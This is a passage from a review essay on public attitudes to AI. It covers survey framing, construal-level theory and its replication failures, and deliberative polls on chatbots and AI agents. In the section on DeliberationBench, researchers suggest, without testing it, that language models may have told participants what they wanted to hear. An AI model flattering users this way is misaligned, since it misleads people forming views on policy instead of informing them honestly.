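Later research suggests that this conflict may be smaller than it seems. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, cite a 2014 study in which people were more willing to support fully autonomous cars than to buy one. Some of the reluctance to buy could therefore come from ordinary worries about safety and reliability, rather than from the idea of a car that sacrifices its passengers. In their own US surveys from 2018 and 2020, Horowitz and colleagues found that people were less supportive of AI when it applied directly to their own lives, especially if it took over a task they already did themselves.

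Another problem is that forced choices can leave out the answer people would prefer. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people had to decide which of two groups a car should spare, and they tended to favour the young over the old. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) found that when people could also choose to treat everyone equally, most did. Similarly, job seekers in the hiring experiment could not reject both systems, so the results show which system they preferred but not whether they found either acceptable.

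### Support for uses that people do not trust

In their conjoint experiment, Kreps and colleagues asked people whether they supported each use of AI and whether they trusted it. Support was higher than trust in every area, which the researchers call a "trust paradox". The gap was largest for police surveillance and smallest for social media moderation.

The differences were small, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They were almost the same whether a machine or a human had full control, which suggests that they have little to do with AI making decisions by itself.

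Supporting something without trusting it is not necessarily paradoxical either. *Beyond the machine* describes a tension between people's judgement of risks and benefits and their reservations about privacy, bias and control. Someone might want the police to have a surveillance tool because they worry about crime, but distrust the tool enough to want a judge to supervise its use.

The hiring study found a similar gap between willingness and approval. On average, job seekers rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, and the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job cannot always avoid procedures they dislike, so a company that counted applications as approval would overestimate support for AI hiring.

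### When a fact also adds emphasis

Describing a use also draws respondents' attention to the facts included in the description. Few job seekers would think of a bias audit unprompted, but in the hiring experiment the audit was one of six rows in the table. Part of any feature's effect may come from the researcher mentioning it.

Nussberger and colleagues found signs that a feature affects people's answers more when the survey draws attention to it. In one study, each person saw every combination of high and low stakes and high and low scarcity, which made the differences easy to notice. In another, each person saw only one combination, and the effect of stakes on the choice between accuracy and explanation was a third smaller, while the effect of scarcity was half as large. When the researchers also stopped mentioning that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of stakes remained statistically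 significant but the effect of scarcity did not. The samples also differed, so emphasis may not explain the whole decline.

A feature can also lead people to make assumptions that the researcher did not intend. People who read that a human makes the final decision may infer that the system is more accurate, or that the employer is more considerate. The experiment then measures the combined effect of the feature and these assumptions. Stating the error rate, as Wang and colleagues did, prevents some of these assumptions but not all.

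Despite this objection, changed answers can still be reasonable, because whether a person can stop a missile matters even if a survey had to point it out. But emphasis makes the size of an effect a poor guide to how much a feature would matter in everyday life, where people don't see the features listed in a table. Researchers could measure the effect of emphasis by giving everyone the same complete description and varying only how prominently it presents human control.

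## Experiments on abstract thinking and psychological distance

A detailed description of an AI system gives people new facts, but it may also change how they think about the system. Construal-level theory is about this second effect. A construal is a mental representation, and according to Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* (2003), people represent an event differently depending on how far off it is in time. They think of a distant event in terms of a few general features that seem essential, and of a near one in terms of concrete details. A scientist might think of a study as advancing science when it is a year away, but as entering data on the day.

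The abstract thought in this example is about why someone does something, and the concrete one is about how. Trope and Liberman argue that this difference affects what people prefer. When choosing for the distant future rather than the near future, they argue, people care more about how valuable an outcome would be and less about how easily they could get it. In one of their experiments, one radio had good sound and a poor built-in clock, while another had poor sound and a good clock. People preferred good sound, a radio's main purpose, more strongly when choosing for the more distant future.

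Trope and Liberman suggest that this starts as a sensible habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so at first they can think only about its general purpose. They then keep the habit even when they know as much about a distant event as about a near one. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) describes four ways something can be distant from a person's own here and now. It can be far away in time, be far away in space, concern other people, or be hypothetical.

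### How the theory might explain the gap

According to this explanation, a general question about AI makes it feel distant because the question names no task or place. Distance makes people think abstractly, which raises approval because they give more weight to what AI could achieve than to what could go wrong. A question about a specific use should have the opposite effect.

The last link holds only under a condition. Trope and Liberman expect distance to make something more attractive only if its abstract meaning is more attractive than its details. Helping another person sounds better than giving a dollar to a stranger in the subway late at night, so it should appeal more from a distance. Cheating sounds worse than glancing at a neighbour's exam paper, so it should appeal less. A weighted average shows what this implies for AI:

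approval = a × H + (1 − a) × L

If a person's support for AI is a weighted average of how much they like its purposes (H) and how much they like the practical details (L), the weights can differ between questions. When the weight on purposes is a₁ for a general question and a₂ for a specific one, the gap between general and specific support is (a₁ − a₂) × (H − L). Thinking more abstractly about the general question makes a₁ larger than a₂, so the gap is positive only if the person likes the purposes more than the details.

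| Invented respondent | H | L | General question (a = 0.7) | Specific question (a = 0.4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the purposes more than the details | 80 | 40 | 68 | 56 | +12 |
| Likes the details more than the purposes | 30 | 40 | 33 | 36 | −3 |

Someone who believes that companies develop AI mainly to replace workers might like the purposes less. The theory can therefore fit Pew's 2024 survey, in which the gap was positive for AI experts and slightly negative for the public, but it could have fit the reverse result just as easily. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure H and L first and then predict the sign of each person's gap.

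General questions may also not make AI feel distant. Many Americans think first of chatbots, which they may have used that day, and Quinnipiac's general question asked about people's own day-to-day lives. Naming a specific use can make AI feel further away when few people have encountered that use, as with autonomous missiles.

### Multiculturalism in principle and in practice

The best support for the link between abstract thinking and approval comes from research on other political subjects. Pacific Standard's *Why We Keep Failing to Pass Comprehensive Immigration Reform* describes experiments that Kumar Yogeeswaran and Nilanjana Dasgupta published in 2014. They had some Americans think about the broad goals of multiculturalism and others about specific ways to achieve them. Thinking about specific measures led to more negative attitudes, partly because white Americans perceived a threat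 to their values, customs and national identity, though not to the country's resources. The effects on prejudice varied with people's politics.

Lipourli, Gardikiotis and Tiliakou (2018) found the same pattern in *Abstract Versus Concrete Construals of Multiculturalism Affect Intentions to Help Immigrants*. People had more positive attitudes to multiculturalism, and were more willing to help immigrants, after a description of its goals than after a description of how to achieve them.

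Concrete details do not always reduce support. *The Devil's in the Details* (2012), a dissertation on the same subject, reports three experiments. In the first two, the abstract description reduced prejudice and the concrete one increased it. The third used a different concrete description, which included the values and practices of both the majority and minorities. This description made people feel less threatened and reduced their prejudice, so the content of the details mattered as well as the level of abstraction.

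Toma, Carter and Phillips (2025), in *Diversity?*, asked people about the value of diversity either for most groups or for their own. In the first three studies, with 61 Dutch students, 70 Dutch employees and 95 white American workers, support for diversity was higher when the question was about most groups. The differences were 0.89, 0.52 and 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers are spread). In the larger fourth study, with 194 participants, there was no detectable difference in attitudes.

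Participants in the fourth study also listed advantages and disadvantages of diversity. Those who considered most groups listed slightly more advantages than those who considered their own group (4.36 against 3.87, a difference that could be due to chance) and about as many disadvantages. The similar number of disadvantages doesn't support the theory's claim that concrete thinking brings drawbacks to mind. In the third study, the difference between most groups and one's own was larger among people with egalitarian beliefs. The weighted average predicts this, because these people are more likely to value the purpose of diversity.

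Even the positive results have another explanation. Someone who believes that most companies need more diversity but that their own has enough would answer the two questions differently, even without thinking about one more abstractly than the other. Questions about AI have the same problem, because naming a specific use changes the subject as well as the level of abstraction.

Experiments can avoid this problem by changing how people think while keeping the subject the same. *Reconstruing Intolerance* describes studies that prompted some people to think abstractly and others concretely before measuring their tolerance of gay men, lesbians, Muslims and atheists. Abstract thinking made conservatives more tolerant. People in both conditions judged the same groups, so a change in the subject cannot explain the result.

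Polls on other subjects don't consistently show more support for a general idea than for its specifics. According to Pacific Standard, Americans favour less government spending but oppose almost every specific cut, yet they like the individual parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, much more than the law as a whole. If abstract thinking simply raised approval, the law as a whole should have been more popular than its parts.

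### The replication in 78 laboratories

The three-link explanation works only if distance makes people think abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. The study, published in a journal in 2026, was a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected any data. The participants' average age was 21.6, and 69% were women.

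The researchers measured abstraction with the Behavior Identification Form, the most common measure in this field. It lists up to 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. When the researchers tested five measures beforehand, this was the only one whose scores changed as expected when they directly asked people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms.

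Each participant took part in one of four experiments, chosen at random, in either its near or its distant version. The experiments on time and space repeated published studies of 32 and 68 people. The team found no suitable study to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so it adapted the same designs. Effects are in standard deviations (d). A positive d means that distance made choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

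| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Average abstract choices, near and distant | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow | Activities next year | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Space | New home just outside one's city | New home near a distant city | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
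| Social | Person similar to oneself | Dissimilar person of another generation | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | None |
| Likelihood | 95% chance of helping a friend move | 5% chance | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | None |

Only distance in time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was 9% as large as the original effect. On average, imagining the activities next year instead of tomorrow changed about one choice for every three people. The effect was also inconsistent, with five of the 19 activities clearly showing it and another five clearly showing the opposite.

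The result for social distance came from a flaw in the form. Its abstract descriptions generally sound nicer than its concrete ones, and participants tended to describe a person like themselves more favourably. After the researchers corrected for this, the effect of social distance was 0.006, practically zero, and the effect of time rose to 0.12.

The original studies were too small to reliably detect effects of this size. A two-group experiment needs about 4,900 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, and half of the earlier experiments on distance and abstraction had 70 participants or fewer. With samples that small, an effect this size reaches statistical significance only when chance exaggerates it. If journals favour significant results, the published studies will greatly overstate the true effect.

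Earlier reviews disagree about how serious this problem is. Calderon and colleagues report that a 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and corrected for publication bias, their estimate was close to zero. They also found many more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. But according to Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, the statistical method behind the reanalysis can pull estimates of real effects towards zero, so the estimate does not by itself show that there is no effect.

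*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) avoids that dispute by collecting new data. It repeated 20 published studies, chosen at random, with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals and 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. Because the audit covered the wider literature, its result is hard to blame on one questionnaire or an unlucky choice of studies.

Tests of the theory's further predictions have also had mixed results. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014), Žeželj and Jokić ran four large replications of studies on how distance affects moral judgement. Distance in time had no systematic effect, but social distance affected judgements in the direction that Trope, Liberman and a colleague had reported.

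### The reply from the theory's defenders

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* (2026) attributes the replication's failure to how the laboratories ran it. According to this commentary, many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also argues that the descriptions of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant something sounded, and that the questions meant to check these descriptions did not test the versions participants had seen. The commentary cites recent large studies that support the theory. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the replication's data and a new replication, both of which found that distance in time made people think more abstractly.

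Calderon and colleagues' data help to assess some of these objections. About 17% of participants could not correctly answer a question about the scenario they had just read. Excluding them left the effect of time at 0.08, although its confidence interval now just included zero. Results did not detectably differ between countries or languages. If poor translations had hidden a large effect, the laboratories that used the original English should have found it.

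The dispute over weak descriptions is harder to settle. People rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow, by about one standard deviation, and the differences for the other three kinds of distance were even larger. But the researchers had each person rate a description from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that answers would not depend on memory of their own experiment. The ratings therefore show how distant the descriptions seemed to other participants, not to those who completed the form after reading them.

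Calderon and colleagues cite research suggesting that a modified version of the questionnaire produces larger and more reliable effects of distance in time. Both sides have found an effect of time in the predicted direction, so on that point they disagree mainly about its size and whether the methods were good enough to measure it.

Whether psychological distance could explain the gaps in AI polls depends heavily on the size of this effect. Suppose that AI feels more distant after a general question than after a specific one, by as much as next year feels more distant than tomorrow. Suppose also that each standard deviation of extra abstraction raises approval by half a standard deviation. With the original effect of 0.92, the general question would raise approval by 0.46 standard deviations, or about 18 percentage points if opinion would otherwise be evenly divided. That is more than enough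 to explain most of the gaps. With an effect of 0.08, the rise would be less than two points, and with 0.16, the top of the confidence interval, it would be about three.

However, a question that names no use could make people think abstractly just because it gives no details, even if AI feels close to them. In Calderon and colleagues' pretests, directly asking people to imagine events abstractly or concretely changed their answers on the form by 1.42 standard deviations. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an explanation that depends on psychological distance, but much weaker evidence against one in which general questions prompt abstract thinking directly. The evidence for the second explanation comes from the research on multiculturalism and tolerance, but in much of that research the description changed along with the level of abstraction.

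### Personal stories about policy risks

Distance might also affect opinion without changing how abstractly people think, because they care more about what could happen to them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. Participants wrote a story about their own life under a possible future. An AI system wrote the opening, based on their answers to questions about their circumstances, and suggested how to continue whenever they paused.

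The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. In the story, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The researchers compared the personal stories with an expert-written story on the same issue and with stories participants wrote with the system on an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

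| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

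The stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed opinions about satellite security much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less divisive. Familiarity probably mattered too. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly changed their views.

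Part of the contrast between the two subjects may come from a change in the questions. After the first experiment, the researchers replaced their two policy questions with seven sliders on spending priorities, willingness to oppose cuts, and the importance of the issue. The sliders may have been more sensitive to small changes of opinion.

Each story in these experiments described a harm that a policy could help to prevent, so feeling closer to the harm gave people a reason to support the policy. The experiments didn't measure approval of AI, and they don't show whether making AI feel closer would raise or lower support for it. A story in which AI finds the participant's tumour and one in which AI wrongly rejects their job application might make AI feel equally close but move opinion in opposite directions. There is also little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough by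 itself to change what people do, according to *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a 2025 paper.

### What a test for AI would need

Most of the evidence on AI concerns the first and last steps of the explanation, the question people hear and the approval they report. Kreps and colleagues found less support for three named uses than for AI in general, as the explanation predicts, but they did not measure whether those uses felt closer or made people think more concretely. *Does the Scene Presentation of AI-Generated Photos Affect Travel Intention?* applies construal-level theory to AI-generated pictures, but it examines whether people want to travel, not what they think of the technology.

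Surveys give conflicting evidence on social distance. Horowitz and colleagues found that Americans supported AI less when it applied directly to their own lives, as the theory would predict if people like AI's purposes more than its details. But when Pew asked about the next 20 years, more people expected AI to have a positive effect on themselves than on society. Questions about oneself and about society differ in more than distance, because people know whether AI has been useful to them but can only guess whether it has been useful to everyone else.

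Varying distance in time would be difficult too, because AI is improving quickly. If half of a sample were told that their hospital would use AI to read scans next month, and the other half in ten years, the second group might approve more because they expected a better system. Both versions would at least have to give the same error rate. The researchers would also need to measure how distant the system felt and how abstractly people were thinking about it. If approval did not change, they could then tell whether the delay had failed to make the system feel distant, the distance had failed to make people think more abstractly, or abstract thinking had failed to affect approval.

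A simpler experiment would change people's frame of mind before they hear anything about AI. Half the sample could explain why they try to stay healthy and the other half how they do it. Everyone could then answer the same questions about AI in general and AI that reads scans. If abstract thinking raises approval, people in the "why" group who like AI's purposes more than its details should answer both questions more favourably than similar people in the "how" group. If abstract thinking also causes the gap between answers to the two questions, that gap should shrink when both questions follow the same exercise.

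Such an experiment could also need far fewer people. Under the assumptions above, a change in distance would move approval by only 0.04 standard deviations, and researchers would need nearly 20,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the exercise changed people's thinking as much as the direct instruction did in the pretests, approval would move by about 0.7 standard deviations, and fewer than 100 people would be enough.

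## Deliberative polls on AI

Surveys usually give people a few seconds to say what they think of AI. In a deliberative poll, people answer questions, spend a day or a weekend reading about the subject, questioning experts and talking to other members of the public, and then answer again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly.

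### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023, Meta, the company that owns Facebook, held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. It worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It also asked whether they would like to take part in online discussions, and 5,476 were interested.
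2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.
3. Participants received briefing material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the material.
4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
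5. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all participants.
6. After the weekend, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group took the survey again. The control group had received no material and joined no discussions.

The control group matters because people often change their answers between two surveys even if they have learned nothing in between. Subtracting its change isolates the effect of taking part:

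effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, average support among American participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15, while support in the control group fell from 5.14 to 4.77. Deliberation therefore lowered support by about 0.6 points, and more than a third of the participants' change would probably have happened without it.

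A deliberative poll can test whether the general-specific gap exists because many people have no formed opinion about AI and are guessing. If so, the gap should narrow once participants have learned about AI and discussed it. If the gap persists, it must have another cause, possibly framing or abstract thinking. A narrower gap would be harder to interpret, because participants all read the same description of AI and might end up picturing the same thing.

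### The gap before and after Meta's forum

In each country, the share of participants who thought AI as a whole had a positive impact rose by four to nine percentage points. Chang and colleagues do not calculate the gap between support for AI in general and support for specific uses, but readers can roughly estimate it from their figures.

Many of the 38 proposals would restrict chatbots, so supporting them does not mean approving of a use. Seventeen would let a chatbot or its user do something, such as draw on the user's online activity or have a romantic relationship. The next table compares answers to the general question with average support for those 17, weighted equally.

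| Country | AI has a positive impact, before and after | Average support for 17 proposals, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% and 81.7% | 56.4% and 55.0% | +21.2 and +26.7 |
| Germany | 56.4% and 61.0% | 46.4% and 47.5% | +10.0 and +13.5 |
| Spain | 65.8% and 74.6% | 48.7% and 54.0% | +17.1 and +20.6 |
| United States | 49.8% and 54.4% | 47.7% and 49.2% | +2.1 and +5.2 |

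The gap widened by three to five points in all four countries. The size of the gap means little, because the general question was about AI, the proposals were about chatbots, and the answer options differed. The change in the gap is more informative, because each question had the same wording both times. The widening in any single country could be due to chance, but a large narrowing seems unlikely.

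The gap widened almost entirely on eight proposals that did not require anyone's knowledge or consent, where it grew by five to ten points. On the other nine, which did require knowledge or consent, it changed by less than two points in every country.

Some proposals came in pairs that differed mainly in this condition. The percentages below are averages across the four countries, and the differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

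| What the chatbot would do | Support without notice or consent, before and after | Support with notice or consent, before and after | Difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the user's past conversations | 41% and 32% | 74% and 78% | 33 and 46 points |
| Be as humanlike as possible | 21% and 19% | 50% and 59% | 28 and 40 points |
| Use the user's online activity | 51% and 50% | 70% and 73% | 19 and 23 points |
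| Help the user's relationships with other people | 25% and 23% | 56% and 56% | 32 and 33 points |

Two of the differences between these versions grew by more than ten points, though they should have shrunk if people had distinguished between the versions only because they knew little about chatbots. Comparison with the control group supports this finding for past conversations. Participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States turned against secret use more than the controls did, and became more favourable to a version that let users see and delete their history. The changes in Germany went in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

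The rise in general optimism is less certain, because the published comparisons with the control group cover only the proposals. Answering the same survey twice may by itself have raised the figures. Participants may also have become more positive because they tried the technology, since the share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 60% to 71%. More of them also recognized one of its faults, as the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69%.

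### How many opinions changed

Some participants seem to have begun without an opinion. Before deliberating, 23.5% of American participants did not know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should have to refuse questions outside that role. Afterwards, 12.9% did not know, and support for the restriction had risen from 43% to 58%. Few people would have considered this question before the poll.

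On most proposals, however, average opinion moved little more than it did in the control group. The report makes 144 comparisons, one for each of 36 proposals in each country, and 30 of them show a statistically significant effect, compared with about seven expected by chance alone. Many of the other effects may be real but too small for samples of this size to detect.

An average can also stay the same when people change their minds in opposite directions. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Meta's 2023 forum and in an earlier one on virtual worlds, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. They measured whether people kept their place in the order from least to most supportive, using Kendall's τ, which compares pairs of people. If Anna supports a proposal more than Ben does in both surveys, the pair has kept its order. τ is 1 if every pair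 keeps its order, and it falls as more pairs switch.

Participants switched places more than the control group did on 97% of the questions in the earlier forum and 93% in the later one, so deliberation affected many more opinions than the averages suggest. But the control group switched places too, which could reflect either unformed opinions or careless answering. Goyal and colleagues also had to leave out anyone who gave no opinion in either survey, so their results miss people who formed an opinion for the first time.

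### Three public services in Norway

Opinion moved further in a Norwegian deliberative poll in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The poll asked about three decisions that public authorities might make with the help of AI, and participants rated their support from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The averages come from the supplement to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

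| Use of AI | 118 participants, before and after | 89 controls, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to settle refugees | 4.28 and 5.22 | 4.19 and 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Choosing which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work | 4.32 and 5.17 | 4.00 and 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Deciding who gets parole | 3.58 and 4.49 | 3.49 and 3.42 | +0.97 |

These effects are at least twice as large as the effect of the hopeful news article in the earlier experiment, which used a scale of the same length. Prior knowledge probably matters. Before the event, participants reported knowing little, on average, about how the authorities settle refugees or choose whom to invite to the meetings. Opinions about such unfamiliar procedures should be easier to change than opinions about chatbots, which most participants in Meta's forum had already used.

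Learning the details raised support for all three uses, contrary to the belief that details put people off. But using AI for parole was about 0.7 points less popular than using it to settle refugees, both before and after. Support may have been low overall because people had not formed opinions, but that does not explain why they accepted one use more than another. The poll had no matching question about AI in general, so we cannot tell whether the gap between support for AI in general and support for specific uses changed.

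### AI agents and the Colorado AI Act

Later deliberations dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or paying a bill. Meta's third forum, in October 2024, was about how agents should interact with people. In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) took part in a joint forum with 503 people from the United States and India.

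According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completed an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that ask about their cultural background to agents that guess it from their location or language.

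This matches the hiring experiment, in which job seekers strongly preferred systems that left the decision to a human. But both summaries report the findings without percentages from before and after the deliberation, so they do not show how far opinion moved or whether general and specific answers came closer together. Stanford has announced a 2026 forum with more companies. Asking every participant about AI agents in general and about each task, with the same answer options, would fill this gap at little cost.

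Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberative poll in which 271 people completed the final survey. The largest rise in support, 17.9%, was for letting users select and update what an AI system remembers about them. Support for AI agents acting on their own fell when the proposal did not guarantee transparency. Here too, discussion seems to have increased support for uses people could control and reduced it for other uses.

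The deliberation with topics closest to the AI uses covered in opinion polls took place in October 2025. It concerned the Colorado AI Act, a state law on algorithms that help make decisions about people, rather than systems that generate text or images. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists topics including work, health care, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such algorithms. The deliberation had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

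The lab's summary reports no opinions, but the sample sizes limit what the results can show. If opinion were evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls in the final survey would be about nine percentage points for the national sample and 18 for Colorado. Using the earlier survey as well would reduce these margins somewhat, but the Colorado sample could still reliably detect only large changes. A change of three to five points, like the one in Meta's forum, in the gap between support for AI in general and for specific uses would be too small to detect.

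The true margins of error are probably wider, because people who discuss a subject together influence one another, so 200 people in 20 groups provide less information than 200 people who have never met.

### Sponsors and briefing material

Company sponsorship is an obvious reason to doubt the results, because a company that sells chatbots gains if a respected university reports that people like AI more after learning about it. Democracy Technologies, a news site, describes Meta's collaboration with Stanford as the first deliberative poll a private company initiated to collect opinions relevant to its own products.

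The organisers reply that Stanford administers the process, outside experts check the material, and the results are public. For the forum on AI agents, the reviewers included two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that Meta supports independent researchers who will evaluate the data.

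These safeguards make it harder to manipulate the answers, but a sponsor can still influence the questions. In 2023, Meta chose the four countries, and the proposals covered how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should offer them. The results are therefore better evidence of how people want chatbots to behave than of whether they want chatbots. Sponsorship probably doesn't fully explain the growth in support, because support also grew in Norway, where researchers ran the poll.

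Briefing material presents a similar problem even without a sponsor. Someone has to decide which arguments to include and how much space to give each, and two fair-minded committees could decide differently. The alarming article in the news experiment had twice the effect of the hopeful one, so a briefing that gave dangers and benefits equal space might still push people in one direction.

Discussion may correct some of this or add a bias of its own. Goyal and colleagues analysed 6,232 statements from 116 groups of American students who had discussed political reform, climate and the economy. Opinion in a group tended to move towards the position its members voiced most support for, even among people who said nothing on that topic. The relationship was stronger when speakers gave good reasons, but new information made no comparable difference. The researchers controlled for the groups' initial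 opinions but did not assign the arguments at random, so people may have spoken for a proposal because they were already changing their minds.

An experiment could separate these influences by giving half of the groups one committee's briefing and the other half a different committee's. If both halves ended with the same opinions, the choice of material would matter little. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites earlier experiments that separated parts of the method, but the AI forums compared people who went through the whole process with people who went through none of it.

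### Who agrees to take part

Only 9.4% of the people YouGov first surveyed for Meta's forum took part, and they had already chosen to join a panel. The Norwegian researchers started with a random sample of the population, which is better, but only 207 of the 24,001 people they drew joined the study. Of the participants, 61% had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part. Participants were also more likely to have voted and less likely to be over 70. Weighting the results by age, sex and county hardly changed them, but could not correct for an interest in technology, which the population register does not record.

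A control group does not solve this problem, because its members also volunteered. Comparing the two groups shows whether deliberation changed volunteers' opinions, but not whether it would change the opinions of people unwilling to take part.

Participants in a deliberative poll can differ from the control group from the start. About 40% of the Germans whom Meta's organisers invited turned up and finished, while 81% of the German controls completed their second survey, which was a much smaller commitment. Before any discussion, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. Chang and colleagues reply that the differences were small and that both groups were on the same side of the scale.

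That is reassuring about the groups' general outlook, but less so about the estimated effects. The largest German effect was 1.01 points, on whether chatbots should take information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. More than half of it came from falling support in the control group, which had started out more favourable than the participants. If part of that fall was a return to a more typical level, the estimated effect of deliberation is too high.

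### Informed opinions and an uninformed public

Even with a perfect sample and flawless material, a deliberative poll would give the considered opinions of only a few hundred people, while everyone else would have the opinions they started with. In Meta's forum, the share of American participants who wanted a chatbot to say that it is a bot in every response fell from 34% to 19%, as participants came to prefer less frequent reminders. A company that followed the 19% figure would be designing for people who had spent a weekend learning how chatbots work, which most of its users had not done.

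*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage can carry the participants' reasons to the wider public. If the sample is representative, arguments that persuaded its members should also persuade many other people. This is plausible for a question that newspapers cover, such as whether to regulate AI in hiring, but less plausible for the wording of a reminder in a chatbot. In that case, one of the two surveys measures what people want now, and the other measures what they would want if they knew more.

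Smaller events can explain such differences better than a poll. For a workshop on AI in public services, the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, wrote three stories about possible future services, including a digital companion for pregnant women. Citizens discussed them in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and completed a survey. Five groups are too few for reliable percentages, but a story lets people say which part of a service bothers them and suggest changes that no survey had offered. The British citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation had a similar strength because jurors had time to give reasons for their preferences.

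### Discussion with a language model

Deliberative polls are expensive, so it would be useful to know whether talking to a chatbot has the same effect. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the two using 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, including Meta's forum on chatbots and others on climate, voting, taxes and benefits. They recruited 4,088 US adults online and randomly assigned each to one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

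Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

Support for proposals tended to move in the same direction after conversations with a model as in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant both for proposals on chatbots and for those on other policies. It did not appear among people who had talked with a model about travel, so chatbot use alone cannot explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

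The deliberative polls, however, brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while conversations with a model left the distance between them practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger with opposing views is less likely to do.

The association also has limits as evidence. It concerns average changes across many proposals, so a model could still move opinion the wrong way on a particular one. The two methods may agree only because both introduce people to the best-known arguments. The comparison also treats deliberative polls as the standard, even though experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing material. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they advise against training models to reproduce the polls' results,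 partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than the poll did.

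## How public preferences have been collected for training AI systems

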